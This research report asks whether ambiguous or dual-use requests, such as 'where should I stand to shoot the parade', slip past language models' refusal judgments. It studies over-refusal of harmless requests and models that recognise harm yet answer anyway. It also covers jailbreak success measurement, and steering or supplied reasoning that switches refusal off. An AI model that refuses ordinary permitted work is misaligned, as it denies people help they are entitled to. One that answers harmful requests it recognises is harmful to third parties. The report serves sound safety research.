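# Whether underspecified requests bypass refusal judgments in language models

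## Underspecified requests, refusals and how a chat model reads a prompt

An underspecified request leaves out information needed to judge whether answering it would be harmful. For example, either a photographer or a gunman might ask, "Where should I stand to shoot the parade?", and a list of rooftops would help both. Chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, often receive such requests, and their developers train them to decline the harmful ones.

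According to the commitment hypothesis, the model settled on the camera interpretation before it judged harm, so it never judged the gun interpretation. According to the main rival account, it registered the danger and answered anyway. Making a model spell out the possible meanings of a request would help if the commitment hypothesis is correct, but might do nothing if the rival account is.

Saparina and Lapata (2025) defend part of the hypothesis in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. They argue that large language models often respond to ambiguous requests by implicitly committing to one interpretation, and they list safety risks among the consequences. However, their experiments cover conversational question answering and semantic parsing (turning sentences into formal representations), so separate evidence is needed to show that committing to one interpretation leads a model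 to miss a harm judgment.

### Kinds of underspecification

A request can leave at least five different things open.

| What is open | Request | Harmless case | Harmful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word's sense | Where should I stand to shoot the parade? | With a camera | With a gun |
| The structure | How do I stop a man with a knife? | The man holds the knife | The asker uses the knife |
| A referent | The dog bit my neighbour. How do I have him put down? | The dog | The neighbour |
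| A detail | Which poison works fastest? | On rats | On people |
| The purpose | How do I open this lock without the key? | The owner lost the key | The asker is a burglar |

Linguists have names for most of these, which Huang (2025) reviews in *Who won the last elections?*, a thesis on question answering. Lexical ambiguity occurs when a word has unrelated meanings, as "bank" does. In structural ambiguity, a phrase such as "with a knife" can attach to more than one part of the sentence. In referential ambiguity, a pronoun or description could refer to several things. In one of Huang's examples, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was asked "When did we become a unified country?", assumed "we" meant the United States and answered accordingly.

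Unlike an ambiguous sentence, a sentence with a missing detail may have only one reading, which is incomplete. The standard example in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) is "Don't spend too much", which does not specify whether to save money, time or something else. The paper treats underspecification as the wider category. Every ambiguous sentence is underspecified, since readers need outside information to tell which reading is meant, but many underspecified sentences are not ambiguous.

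The lock request differs from the others because its wording is unambiguous, and the owner and the burglar mean the same thing by it. It is a dual-use request, meaning that it serves a legitimate and a harmful purpose equally well and does not state which is intended. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts around this problem. Each set keeps the task fixed while the stated intent moves from benign through dual-use to malicious. To settle on one purpose, a model would have to assume something about the person asking, which is different from choosing between two meanings of "shoot". Evidence about word senses therefore does not automatically apply to dual-use requests.

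Vagueness differs from ambiguity in that a vague expression has a single general meaning with blurred limits, rather than a few distinct readings. Huang borrows an example from the linguist Christopher Kennedy: coffee beans at $1.50 a pound are not expensive and beans at $20 are, but people hesitate to say either way at $9.25. Semanticists write the meaning of "expensive" as "costs at least *d*", where the context supplies the threshold *d*. Requests can also be vague in ways that bear on harm. "Explain in some detail how car thieves work" could call for a paragraph of common knowledge, a working manual, or anything in between. There is no separate innocent reading to pick, so the model has to decide how much detail to give.

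### How models come to refuse

After its initial training, a language model continues text and has no particular tendency to decline anything. Developers add that tendency with further training. In the simplest version, they pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers, then train the model on both sets to reproduce the answers. Many then add reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and strengthens the tendencies that produced the high-scoring ones.

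A model can learn a cruder rule from such pairs than its trainers intend. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned small open models on 1,024 ordinary pairs and 256 safety pairs, varying only the form of the refusals. When the refusals opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, and declined, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. When the refusals gave the reason without the apology, compliance on the same set was 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test but rose from 2% to 6% on another. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrases teach a model to react to surface wording.

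Declining a harmless request in this way is called over-refusal. It has been a familiar complaint since at least *XSTest* (2023), a test suite that discussed Llama 2 models refusing requests such as how to "kill a Python process" (stop a running program). Such refusals are also hard to explain with a simple version of the commitment hypothesis. The sensible reading of "blow up a balloon" has nothing to do with explosives, so if the model had settled on that reading and judged only that, it would have answered. Either it settled on a strange reading, or it was responding to the words themselves.

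The opposite error occurs when the wording is bland. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's earlier refusal training treated each request as either safe or unsafe. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, which was trained that way, two requests for the same electrical specifications for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light". In the published excerpts of its reasoning, o3 mentions pyrotechnic calculations for the first request and discusses explosives and policy for the second. It appears to have committed to one reading of each request, but the excerpts have gaps, and o3 could judge harm without writing it down. Beginning with GPT-5, OpenAI has shifted its training towards judging the answer rather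 than the request.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a prompt that someone crafts to get past a model's safeguards and obtain an answer it would normally refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{answers to attack prompts that a judge scores as harmful}}{\text{all answers to attack prompts that the judge scored}}$$

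The judge is nearly always another language model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons in which a group of models first checks whether an answer is a refusal, and decodes it if it is in a cipher or otherwise disguised. The group then gives the answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the hazardous behaviour as acceptable and one for giving practical help with it. For most kinds of hazard, a 2 on either score makes the answer a violation.

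The rate of unsafe answers to attack prompts means little without a baseline, because models give some harmful answers without any attack. Across eight open-weight models, Maple and colleagues found unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of attack prompts.

Judges also make many mistakes. When Maple and colleagues compared their judge with human labels, it passed 16.4% of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. These error rates cannot hold for the full benchmark run, where the judge reported a violation rate of 18.65%. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report a rate at least that high even if every answer were safe. Presumably the full run contained more plain refusals, which are easy to score. A judge's error rate on one set of answers is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared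 four published judge models with human labels and found them barely better than chance on attacked outputs. However, its sample contained only answers that another judge had already flagged, so the result applies to hard cases.

Reported success rates also depend on how attempts are counted. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes averaging success over all attempts at a harmful goal from counting the goal as reached if any one of *N* attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently works one time in ten, the first method gives 10%, while the second, with ten attempts, gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, for the same model and attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attacks and models fail for reasons like this. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and if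 the judges and prompts behind them measure those quantities properly.

### How a chat model reads a prompt

A chat model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps an internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, and it updates that state through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer of the standard design, the transformer, like this:

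$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the state of token *i* as it enters layer *l*. The attention step, Attn, draws information from the states of tokens 1 to *i*. The MLP step, a small network, then processes only token *i*'s state.

The subscript 1:*i* matters most for ambiguity because it means that a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "Where should I stand to shoot the parade with my new lens?", the state at "shoot" is exactly the same as it would be if the sentence ended in "rifle". The model cannot revise that state later, but the state at "lens" draws on it and can combine information from both words.

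Fixed early states make it possible for a model to commit early to one sense of "shoot", but they don't show that it does. Each state is a list of several thousand numbers, which can hold traces of both senses, and the computation at a later token can use whichever one is relevant.

A few tokens that the user never sees follow the request. All chat models of this type continue a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, so software must mark who is speaking. It wraps the user's message in a template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the message, a marker that closes it, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without the last marker, the model might continue writing the user's message instead of replying, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

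These closing template tokens carry no content of their own, but they are the first positions after the request, and the model produces the first word of its answer from the last of them. A judgment of the whole request can only form at the request's final token or later. Arditi and colleagues therefore measure at the template tokens to see how the model forms its response. Once the answer begins, its words join the sequence too. An opening such as "Great spots for photographers include" reflects one reading of the request, and every later token can draw on it.

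### Directions, steering and patching

Much of the evidence from inside models rests on a simple piece of arithmetic. Researchers run a model on two classes of prompts, record the internal state at a chosen layer and token position, average each class and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is a direction in the space of internal states. Suppose a toy model's states have two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give the states (4, 6) and (6, 6), and two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so their difference is *r* = (3, 4). Dividing *r* by its length, 5, gives the unit direction $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8).

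Suppose a new prompt has the state (3, 2). Its position along the direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. This is closer to the harmless mean of 2.8 than to the harmful mean of 7.8, so the prompt resembles the harmless examples, and the model may represent it as harmless.

Steering means changing the state and watching what the model does. Adding *r* moves the new prompt to (6, 6), which is 8.4 along the direction and well inside the harmful range. Researchers can also erase the direction by subtracting the state's component along it, $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$. In the toy case, that leaves (0.96, −0.72), which is at zero along the direction. If the model starts refusing harmless requests after the addition, or stops refusing harmful ones after the erasure, the direction has some causal effect on refusal.

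A difference of means captures everything that separates the two classes, so if the harmful prompts are also longer or blunter, *r* will include length and bluntness. Researchers therefore need separate evidence to justify the name they give a direction. Arditi and colleagues computed candidates from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every closing template token, and kept the one that best switched refusal off when erased and on when added. That test gave them reason to call it a refusal direction, even though they built it from prompts that differ in harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a distinct direction for harmfulness.

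Activation patching is a way to find where in a model a piece of information affects the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one state with the saved version. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the replaced state carried information about which landmark the prompt named. To study an ambiguous request, the researcher could use two versions ending in "lens" and "rifle", and measure the chance of refusal instead of the city.

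*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, gives the usual score, where the clean run shows the behaviour under study and the corrupted run does not:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

In the toy model, let the tendency to refuse equal the position along $\hat{r}$. The clean prompt is the harmful (4, 6), which scores 7.2, and the corrupted prompt is the harmless (3, 1), which scores 2.6. Copying only the second number from the clean prompt into the corrupted one gives (3, 6), which scores 6.6. This restores 4.0 of the 4.6-point difference, or 87%. Copying only the first number restores 13%.

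Those shares add up to 100% because the toy model is linear, but in real models they need not. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where two components must both be active for a behaviour to appear. Copying their clean states into the corrupted run one at a time restores nothing, although both components matter. If either component is enough on its own, copying one corrupted state into the clean run changes nothing, because the other component still produces the behaviour. The first procedure tests whether a state is enough to restore the behaviour, and the second tests whether the behaviour needs that state. A patch that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a state is irrelevant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends adding new families of prompts and patching unrelated states as controls, since a copied state can disturb the model just by being out of place in its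 new context.

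## Four ways an ambiguous request can get an unsafe answer

When a model answers a gunman's question about shooting the parade with a list of rooftops, the commitment hypothesis explains the mistake with four premises:

1. The model settles on one reading, in this case the camera.
2. It settles before it judges harm.
3. Its harm judgment covers only the reading it settled on.
4. It does not revise the choice later, for example while writing the answer.

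If the model had kept both readings open, or judged both, it would have considered the gun. If it could revise its choice of reading, it might detect the problem halfway through the list and stop. Saparina and Lapata describe a failure to revise in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. These models can generate thousands of tokens based on a wrong interpretation, which reinforces the original error.

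The strong form of the hypothesis includes premise 2 in its literal sense, that the model makes no harm judgment of any kind before it settles on a reading. The weak form drops that premise and allows the model to judge harm while it is still settling, as long as the judgment covers only the reading it ends up with. If researchers found a harm judgment forming while both senses of "shoot" were still active, the strong form would be wrong. The weak form could still be true if the model settled on the camera sense and the judgment depended only on that sense.

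Both forms apply only if the model would have refused the request had it read it correctly. A researcher can check this by spelling out the harmful reading, such as by adding "with my rifle". If the model still answers, its choice of reading did not cause the unsafe answer. With a dual-use request, such as the one about the lock, the model would settle on the user's purpose instead of a reading.

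### Three rival explanations

The main rival account, which this report calls unheeded harm, is that the model registers the harm but does not refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes one way this could happen. The experiment copied parts of the internal state of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, between matched requests. Copying only the part that represents moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgment but 24% of the effect on refusal. The size of that gap is uncertain because the experiment used only 42 pairs of requests. But a model that works this way could recognise that helping a gunman is wrong without that recognition having much effect on whether it refuses.

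Models sometimes do this openly in their written reasoning. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful reasoning, has one label for reasoning in which the model admits it should refuse and then argues for answering anyway, and another for reasoning in which it recasts the request as fictional or academic, and therefore acceptable. A model that argues for a harmless reading has probably noticed the harmful one, even if it seems committed to the harmless one.

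A model might also register the harm only while writing the answer, which is late recognition. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found this pattern when they ran certain jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The harm signal was low at the end of the prompt but appeared within the first 32 tokens of the answer. By then, they argue, the model was already on course to comply. The parade request could go the same way. The model would first interpret it as a request about cameras, and the harm signal would rise once its list of rooftops with clear sight lines began to resemble advice for a sniper. The commitment hypothesis also predicts a low harm signal up to the start of the answer, but it predicts no rise afterward, because the model would still be interpreting the request as only about cameras.

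Finally, the model may weigh both readings and help because helping seems best on balance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends something like this. Claude should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most senders are probably curious or worried about safety, so Claude should probably tell them what not to mix. Helping the occasional poisoner is then a known drawback of the policy rather than an oversight. The document describes Anthropic's aims, so it is not evidence that Claude reasons this way.

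Weighing and unheeded harm can look alike, since in both cases the model registers the harm and answers. But a model that weighs will start refusing once the possible harm is bad enough, whereas an unheeded signal has little influence however strong it gets. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that open-weight models identified a harm but gave guidance anyway at rates ranging from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance. Weighing could explain that spread if the models treated trafficking as graver, or surveillance as more often legitimate, but so could refusal training that covered trafficking more thoroughly.

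### The arithmetic of weighing and committing

Let *p* be the probability that the harmful reading is the right one. Suppose that answering a harmless request is worth 1, answering a harmful one costs 10, and refusing is worth 0. The expected value of answering is then

$$(1-p)\times 1 - p\times 10 = 1 - 11p$$

A model that weighs both readings therefore answers in full only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. A model that commits to the likelier reading answers whenever *p* is below 1/2, because it then treats *p* as 0. At *p* = 0.3, the committed model acts as if answering were worth 1, but the expected value is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3.

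If misuse would do harm *c*, the model that weighs answers as long as the probability of misuse, *p*, is below 1/(1 + *c*). For a request whose misuse would be a minor nuisance, say *c* = 0.2, that threshold is 1/1.2, or 5/6. The committed model switches to refusing at 1/2, so between 1/2 and 5/6 it refuses requests that are worth answering. At *p* = 0.6, answering is worth 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28, and a refusal turns away the four in ten askers who meant no harm.

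Commitment makes a model insensitive to the stakes, which leads to unsafe answers when the harm is severe and over-refusal when it is mild. The two rules agree for every *p* only when the harm equals the benefit.

This kind of calculation long predates chat models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz derived such a threshold for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and guessed whether they wanted to schedule an appointment. Anthropic gives no formula, but its examples fit this one. It says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Under the formula, the harm would have to be at least 999 times the benefit in the first case and 999,999 times in the second. Anthropic says other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, which implies that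 the harm is smaller than the benefit.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a fixed threshold is not always the best rule, because other features of the choice can change along with the probability. For example, a more explicit request may be both more likely to come from someone malicious and more harmful to answer.

Models can also give a partial answer instead of answering in full or refusing. OpenAI (2025) includes this option in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts without detailed step-by-step instructions. Suppose a partial answer has a value of 0.5 if the asker is harmless and −1 if the asker is harmful, while a full answer to a harmful asker still has a value of −10. If *p* is the probability that the asker is harmful, the partial answer has an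 expected value of 0.5 − 1.5*p*. A model that chooses the option with the highest expected value would then answer in full when *p* is below 1/19, answer partially when *p* is between 1/19 and 1/3, and refuse when *p* is above 1/3.

The model can also ask what the user means. Suppose the delay from asking subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome, and everyone replies honestly. The model can then help the harmless askers and refuse the rest, so asking is worth 0.9 − *p*, which is better than every other option when *p* is between 1% and 90%. But if the harmful askers lie, the model answers everyone and still loses 0.1 to the delay. Asking therefore works better for clarifying an unclear pronoun than for identifying a burglar, who can claim to have lost a key.

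For a model committed to one reading, neither a clarifying question nor a partial answer is the best choice. If it treats *p* as 0, a full answer is worth 1, while asking is worth 0.9 and a partial answer 0.5. If it treats *p* as 1, refusing is best. Partial answers and clarifying questions therefore suggest that a model still treats more than one reading as possible, unless it has learned to respond this way to certain topics.

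### What each account predicts

Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish between these accounts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, makes a similar point about a prompt format that lowers refusal. The format may have damaged the model's harm signal, or left it intact but stopped the model from using it. More or better safety data would address a damaged signal, but if the signal is intact and the model isn't using it, the link between harm and refusal needs repair.

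| Account | Internal harm signal | Asked outright if the request could cause harm | Clarifying questions | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | None for the rejected reading | No, unless the question prompts a second look | None | When the model settles on a harmful reading of a harmless request |
| Unheeded harm | Present by the end of the request | Yes | Few, since the signal has little effect | Possible without a harm signal, if something else triggers refusal |
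| Late recognition | Absent at the end of the request, present during the answer | No from the request alone, yes once the answer is visible | None before the answer begins | Mostly partway through an answer, if at all |
| Weighing | Present, and stronger when the harmful reading is likelier or worse | Yes | When the reply could change the decision | When a small chance of severe harm outweighs the benefit |

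Asking the model outright is the easiest of these tests, but a "yes" is hard to interpret. Uppaal and colleagues took dual-use prompts that models had answered unsafely, showed each model the prompt again, and asked whether it called for an unrestricted answer, a constrained answer or a refusal. If the model picked either of the cautious options, they counted the original answer as a failure to act on a risk the model could recognise. GPT-5.4's unsafe answers were more often of this kind. However, the question itself raises the possibility of harm, so a committed model might consider the gun only because it was asked.

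The answer also depends on what the model is shown when it decides. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate websites. Models that did not reason first said to stop in 62–73% of harmful tasks when shown all of a task's pages together. They also said to stop in 38–44% of matched harmless tasks, so the rate for harmful tasks means little by itself. When agents were about to confirm an action and the relevant fact about a person came from an email several screens earlier, they said to stop in only 2–14% of harmful tasks.

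Reading the harm signal during the original request avoids this problem, because nobody has mentioned harm yet. Some evidence suggests that the signal tracks the model's judgment. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests. Steering the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

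A clarifying question is good evidence that a model has not committed to one reading of a request, but the lack of a question is only weak evidence that it has. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. The agents may have committed more firmly to one reading, or they may have noticed the ambiguity and decided to guess. Even a model that weighs the possible readings perfectly should sometimes skip the question, for instance when the user can easily correct a wrong guess. This does not apply to harmful requests, because a gunman has no reason to correct a model that has helped him.

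Different accounts may also be right about different models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that see from the user's point of view, and one of its requests was about secretly recording another person. Gemini identified the harm when probed but still suggested hiding the camera among potted plants, which fits unheeded harm or weighing. Qwen2.5-Omni answered harmfully and failed the probes, which fits commitment or late recognition, but also ignorance of the harm. Baichuan refused even though it judged the request harmless when probed. The commitment hypothesis has trouble explaining this refusal, just as it has trouble explaining a refusal to say how to blow up a balloon.

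### What "before" means inside a network

A network processes all the tokens of a request in parallel, layer by layer, and may work out what "shoot" means and how risky an answer would be at the same time. In Premise 2, however, the model settles on a reading before it judges harm. "Before" could mean at an earlier token, in an earlier layer, or causally, with the harm judgment using the chosen reading as an input.

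Researchers have measured harm and refusal in all of these ways. Chua and colleagues compare token positions, measuring harm at the last token of the request and refusal at the template tokens that follow. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares layers in a multilingual model and finds that the harm signal is strongest at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal keeps growing into the late layers. Reblitz-Richardson tests causal dependence by patching out harmful content in Llama-3.1-8B. This had a consistent effect on refusal below layer 15 but not at layer 16, so the model's decision was apparently fixed by layer 16. None of these measurements shows when a model settles on an interpretation of an ambiguous request.

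Within a request, a state can influence only higher layers, at the same token or later ones. Coming earlier therefore makes it possible for one state to influence another but does not prove that it does. Suppose that a model interprets "shoot" as using a camera in layer 10, and its harm signal appears in layer 15. The signal could still come directly from the layer 5 representation of "shoot", because each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it. Premise 2 would then be false even though the interpretation came before the harm signal.

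Once the model starts writing, the order of layers matters less. Each new token enters at the bottom layer, so a conclusion from the top layer at one token can affect every layer at the next. Reblitz-Richardson changed the decisions of GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in writing, by supplying the start of its reasoning. Given incriminating analysis, the model refused all seven benign requests in the test, and given exonerating analysis, it complied with six of ten harmful requests that it had otherwise refused.

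Testing premise 1 requires only a point at which to check, not a definition of "before". When the answer begins, the internal states that shape it should carry one reading strongly enough that the other has no influence. In premise 2, "before" has to mean causal dependence. To test this, a researcher could let the model settle on the camera reading, patch in the gun reading, and see whether the harm signal changes to match.

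Premise 3 is also causal, but it requires the rejected reading to have no influence. "Where should I stand to photograph the parade?" has no gun reading, so a model that has settled on the camera reading of "shoot" should show the same harm signal for both words. If "shoot" produces a stronger signal, either the gun reading still has some influence or the model is reacting to the word itself. A request to "shoot photos of the parade" would help distinguish these explanations because it keeps the word but rules out the gun reading.

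Premise 4 requires the model to keep its reading of the request across token positions, from the template tokens to the end of the answer. A harm signal partway through the answer would be evidence against this premise if the gun reading had returned, but not if the model were only reacting to the answer's wording.

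## How people read ambiguous sentences and when they judge them

For decades, psychologists have tested whether readers of ambiguous sentences settle on one interpretation, and whether they can drop it when it turns out to be wrong. Other researchers have studied whether people finish understanding a statement before they evaluate it, which is a human counterpart of premise 2.

### Good-enough processing

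*Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro, 2002) proposes that people often analyse a sentence only partially and can end up with an incomplete or wrong meaning. Older theories assumed that people work out the full grammatical structure of each sentence and derive an accurate meaning from it. According to *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* (Ferreira and Patson, 2007), how much work a listener does depends on what they need the sentence for. Usually they only have to give a suitable reply, and nobody checks the details.

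Readers in a laboratory sometimes spend more than a second on the last words of a difficult sentence, but in conversation the next sentence would already have started. Ferreira and Patson therefore think people rely on quick rules of thumb. One rule is that the first noun names whoever performed the action. When students heard "the dog was bitten by the man" and had to say who did the biting, a large proportion gave the wrong answer. Another rule is to keep an interpretation unless something is clearly wrong with it.

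The Moses illusion is a well-known example of shallow comprehension. When asked how many animals of each type Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although Noah built the ark. According to Ferreira and Patson, people process the question deeply enough to recognise the story but not to tell the two men apart. Similarly, most people asked where the authorities should bury the survivors overlook that survivors are alive.

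People who fall for either question have accepted a word that roughly fits, not picked the wrong one of two meanings, since neither question is ambiguous. In *Prediction, Information Structure, and Good-Enough Language Processing*, Ferreira and Lowder (2016) suggest that people tend to skim whatever a sentence presents as already known and concentrate on what is new. That would explain the Moses illusion, because the question takes Moses's voyage for granted and asks only for a number.

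### Readers who keep a wrong interpretation

The closest evidence that readers commit to one interpretation comes from garden-path sentences, which begin in a way that suggests an interpretation a later word rules out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted. But "ran" needs a subject, and "the deer" is the only candidate, so the sentence means that the man hunted something unspecified while the deer ran into the woods.

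*Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) tested whether readers give up the first interpretation. After each sentence, the researchers asked a question such as "Did the man hunt the deer?", to which the correct answer was "no". Readers could still reasonably guess "yes", since a deer that runs from a hunter is probably the one he is hunting. The researchers therefore compared the garden-path sentences with controls that described similar events but were not misleading. Some controls gave the verb another object ("While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods"). Others reversed the two clauses or put a comma after the verb.

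The last two experiments included verbs like "dress" and "bathe", for which the guess makes no sense. Without an object, "Anna dressed" can only mean that Anna dressed herself, so someone who has fully revised their reading of "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" has no reason to think that Anna dressed the baby.

| Experiment | Type of sentence | Control | Wrong "yes", garden path | Wrong "yes", control |
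|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: one word at a time, 36 readers | Short ("the deer") | Another object | 44.0% | 21.4% |
| 1a | Long ("the deer that was brown and graceful") | Another object | 51.2% | 31.0% |
| 1b: whole sentence, 36 readers | Short | Another object | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| 1b | Long | Another object | 43.7% | 16.3% |
| 2: whole sentence, 24 readers | Noun late ("the brown and juicy steak") | Clauses reversed | 50.8% | 47.5% |
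| 2 | Noun early ("the steak that was brown and juicy") | Clauses reversed | 73.3% | 50.8% |
| 3a: whole sentence, 16 readers | Verbs like "hunt" | Clauses reversed | 75.0% | 49.0% |
| 3a | Verbs like "dress" | Clauses reversed | 65.6% | 12.5% |
| 3b: whole sentence, 16 readers | Verbs like "hunt" | Comma | 71.9% | 41.7% |
| 3b | Verbs like "dress" | Comma | 57.3% | 11.5% |

The controls show that guessing accounts for many of the errors with verbs like "hunt". With verbs like "dress", readers made errors on only about 12% of the controls but on roughly 60% of the garden-path sentences, so the misleading structure added about 50 percentage points to the error rate.

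These readers had noticed that something was wrong and partly fixed it. When Christianson and colleagues asked whether the steak fell to the floor, readers of the garden-path versions answered correctly at least 85% of the time. They had made the steak the subject of "fell" but often still said that Harry had chewed it. They were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

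Errors rose from 51% to 73% when the noun came early in its phrase, which gave readers longer to get used to the wrong interpretation. In experiment 1a, some sentences ended with the deer pacing in a zoo, where nobody would be hunting it. When the phrase was short, this ending reduced errors from 44% to 20%, about the same as in the control. When the phrase was long, the error rate was still 44%. Later evidence could apparently undo the first interpretation if it came soon enough.

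Other garden-path sentences are easier or harder to interpret correctly. Ceháková and Chromý (2023), in *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations*, cite accuracy of around 80% for sentences in which "the editor and the author" looks like one object but is split between two clauses, and around 20% for "The player tossed the ball interfered with the other team".

Readers may make these errors because they never build the correct structure, or because they build it but fail to discard the old one. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues tracked eye movements to try to distinguish these explanations in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (2013). In their first experiment, 24 students read sentences such as one that began "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself". The word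 "himself" clashes with "mother" only for readers who have already made David's mother the subject of "grew worried".

Readers took 120 milliseconds longer to get past "himself", including any time spent rereading, than they did in a version about David's father. The delay was nearly the same, at 118 milliseconds, when a comma after "telephoned" removed the garden path. So garden-path readers seemed to have the correct subject in place by that point in the sentence.

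In the second experiment, 28 people read that a dog peed on a truck "While Frank dried off". The next sentence said that Frank finished drying himself. Without a comma after "off", readers spent 341 milliseconds on the words "himself off" when they first reached them, compared with 301 with it. When the first sentence was about grass, which nobody dries, the comma made almost no difference (310 and 316 milliseconds). Slattery and colleagues concluded that the readers had built the correct structure, but that the idea of Frank drying the truck was still active and interfered with the next sentence.

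Ceháková and Chromý describe a later, alternative explanation from Huang and Ferreira. Readers may build two fragments and never join them into a single grammatical sentence. In the first, the manager telephones David's mother, and in the second, she grows worried. The second fragment alone would be enough to cause the delay at "himself".

On either account, the readers held two incompatible interpretations at once. This resembles commitment because they kept the first interpretation despite the evidence against it. But a fully committed reader would process the rest of the sentence as if no other interpretation existed, and these readers did not.

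The discarded interpretation can also affect what people write. In *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences* (2006), van Gompel and colleagues showed people a garden-path sentence and then gave them the start of another sentence to finish, such as "While the nurse washed". In their first experiment, people gave the verb an object in 33.6% of completions, compared with 29.1% when a comma in the earlier sentence had removed the ambiguity. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) reports these figures and finds a similar after-effect in language models. The difference in people is only 4.5 points, but it is hard to attribute to a leading question, because nobody asked them about the sentence they had read.

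Words that a speaker corrects also continue to affect listeners. Ferreira and Patson describe an experiment in which people heard instructions like "Hop the shark er the frog two spaces to the left". They almost never picked up the shark, but they kept looking at it well after the correction.

### Words with two senses

The parade request is ambiguous because of the word "shoot", not because of its grammar. People seem to consider more than one sense of such a word, but only briefly. In a 1979 experiment, David Swinney played people passages containing words such as "bugs" while showing strings of letters on a screen, and asked them to decide whether each string was a real word. Right after hearing "bugs", people recognised both "ant" and "spy" faster than unrelated words, even when the passage was clearly about insects. A few syllables later, they were faster only for "ant".

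Without helpful context, people usually give an ambiguous word its most common meaning, or one they met recently. *Recovery from misinterpretations during online sentence processing*, by Blott, Rodd and colleagues, examined what happens when that choice is wrong. In the study, 96 adults read sentences such as "Sally worried that the ball was going to be too crowded" and decided whether each one made sense. Four to eight words separated the ambiguous noun from the word that revealed its meaning, so that readers would already have taken "ball" to mean the toy rather than the dance.

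Readers did not always reinterpret the noun, and when they did, it took extra time. Some evidence suggested that people with larger vocabularies and more reading experience reinterpreted it more efficiently. Unlike the deer sentence, these sentences have ordinary grammar, so readers can fail to revise their interpretation even when the syntax is not awkward.

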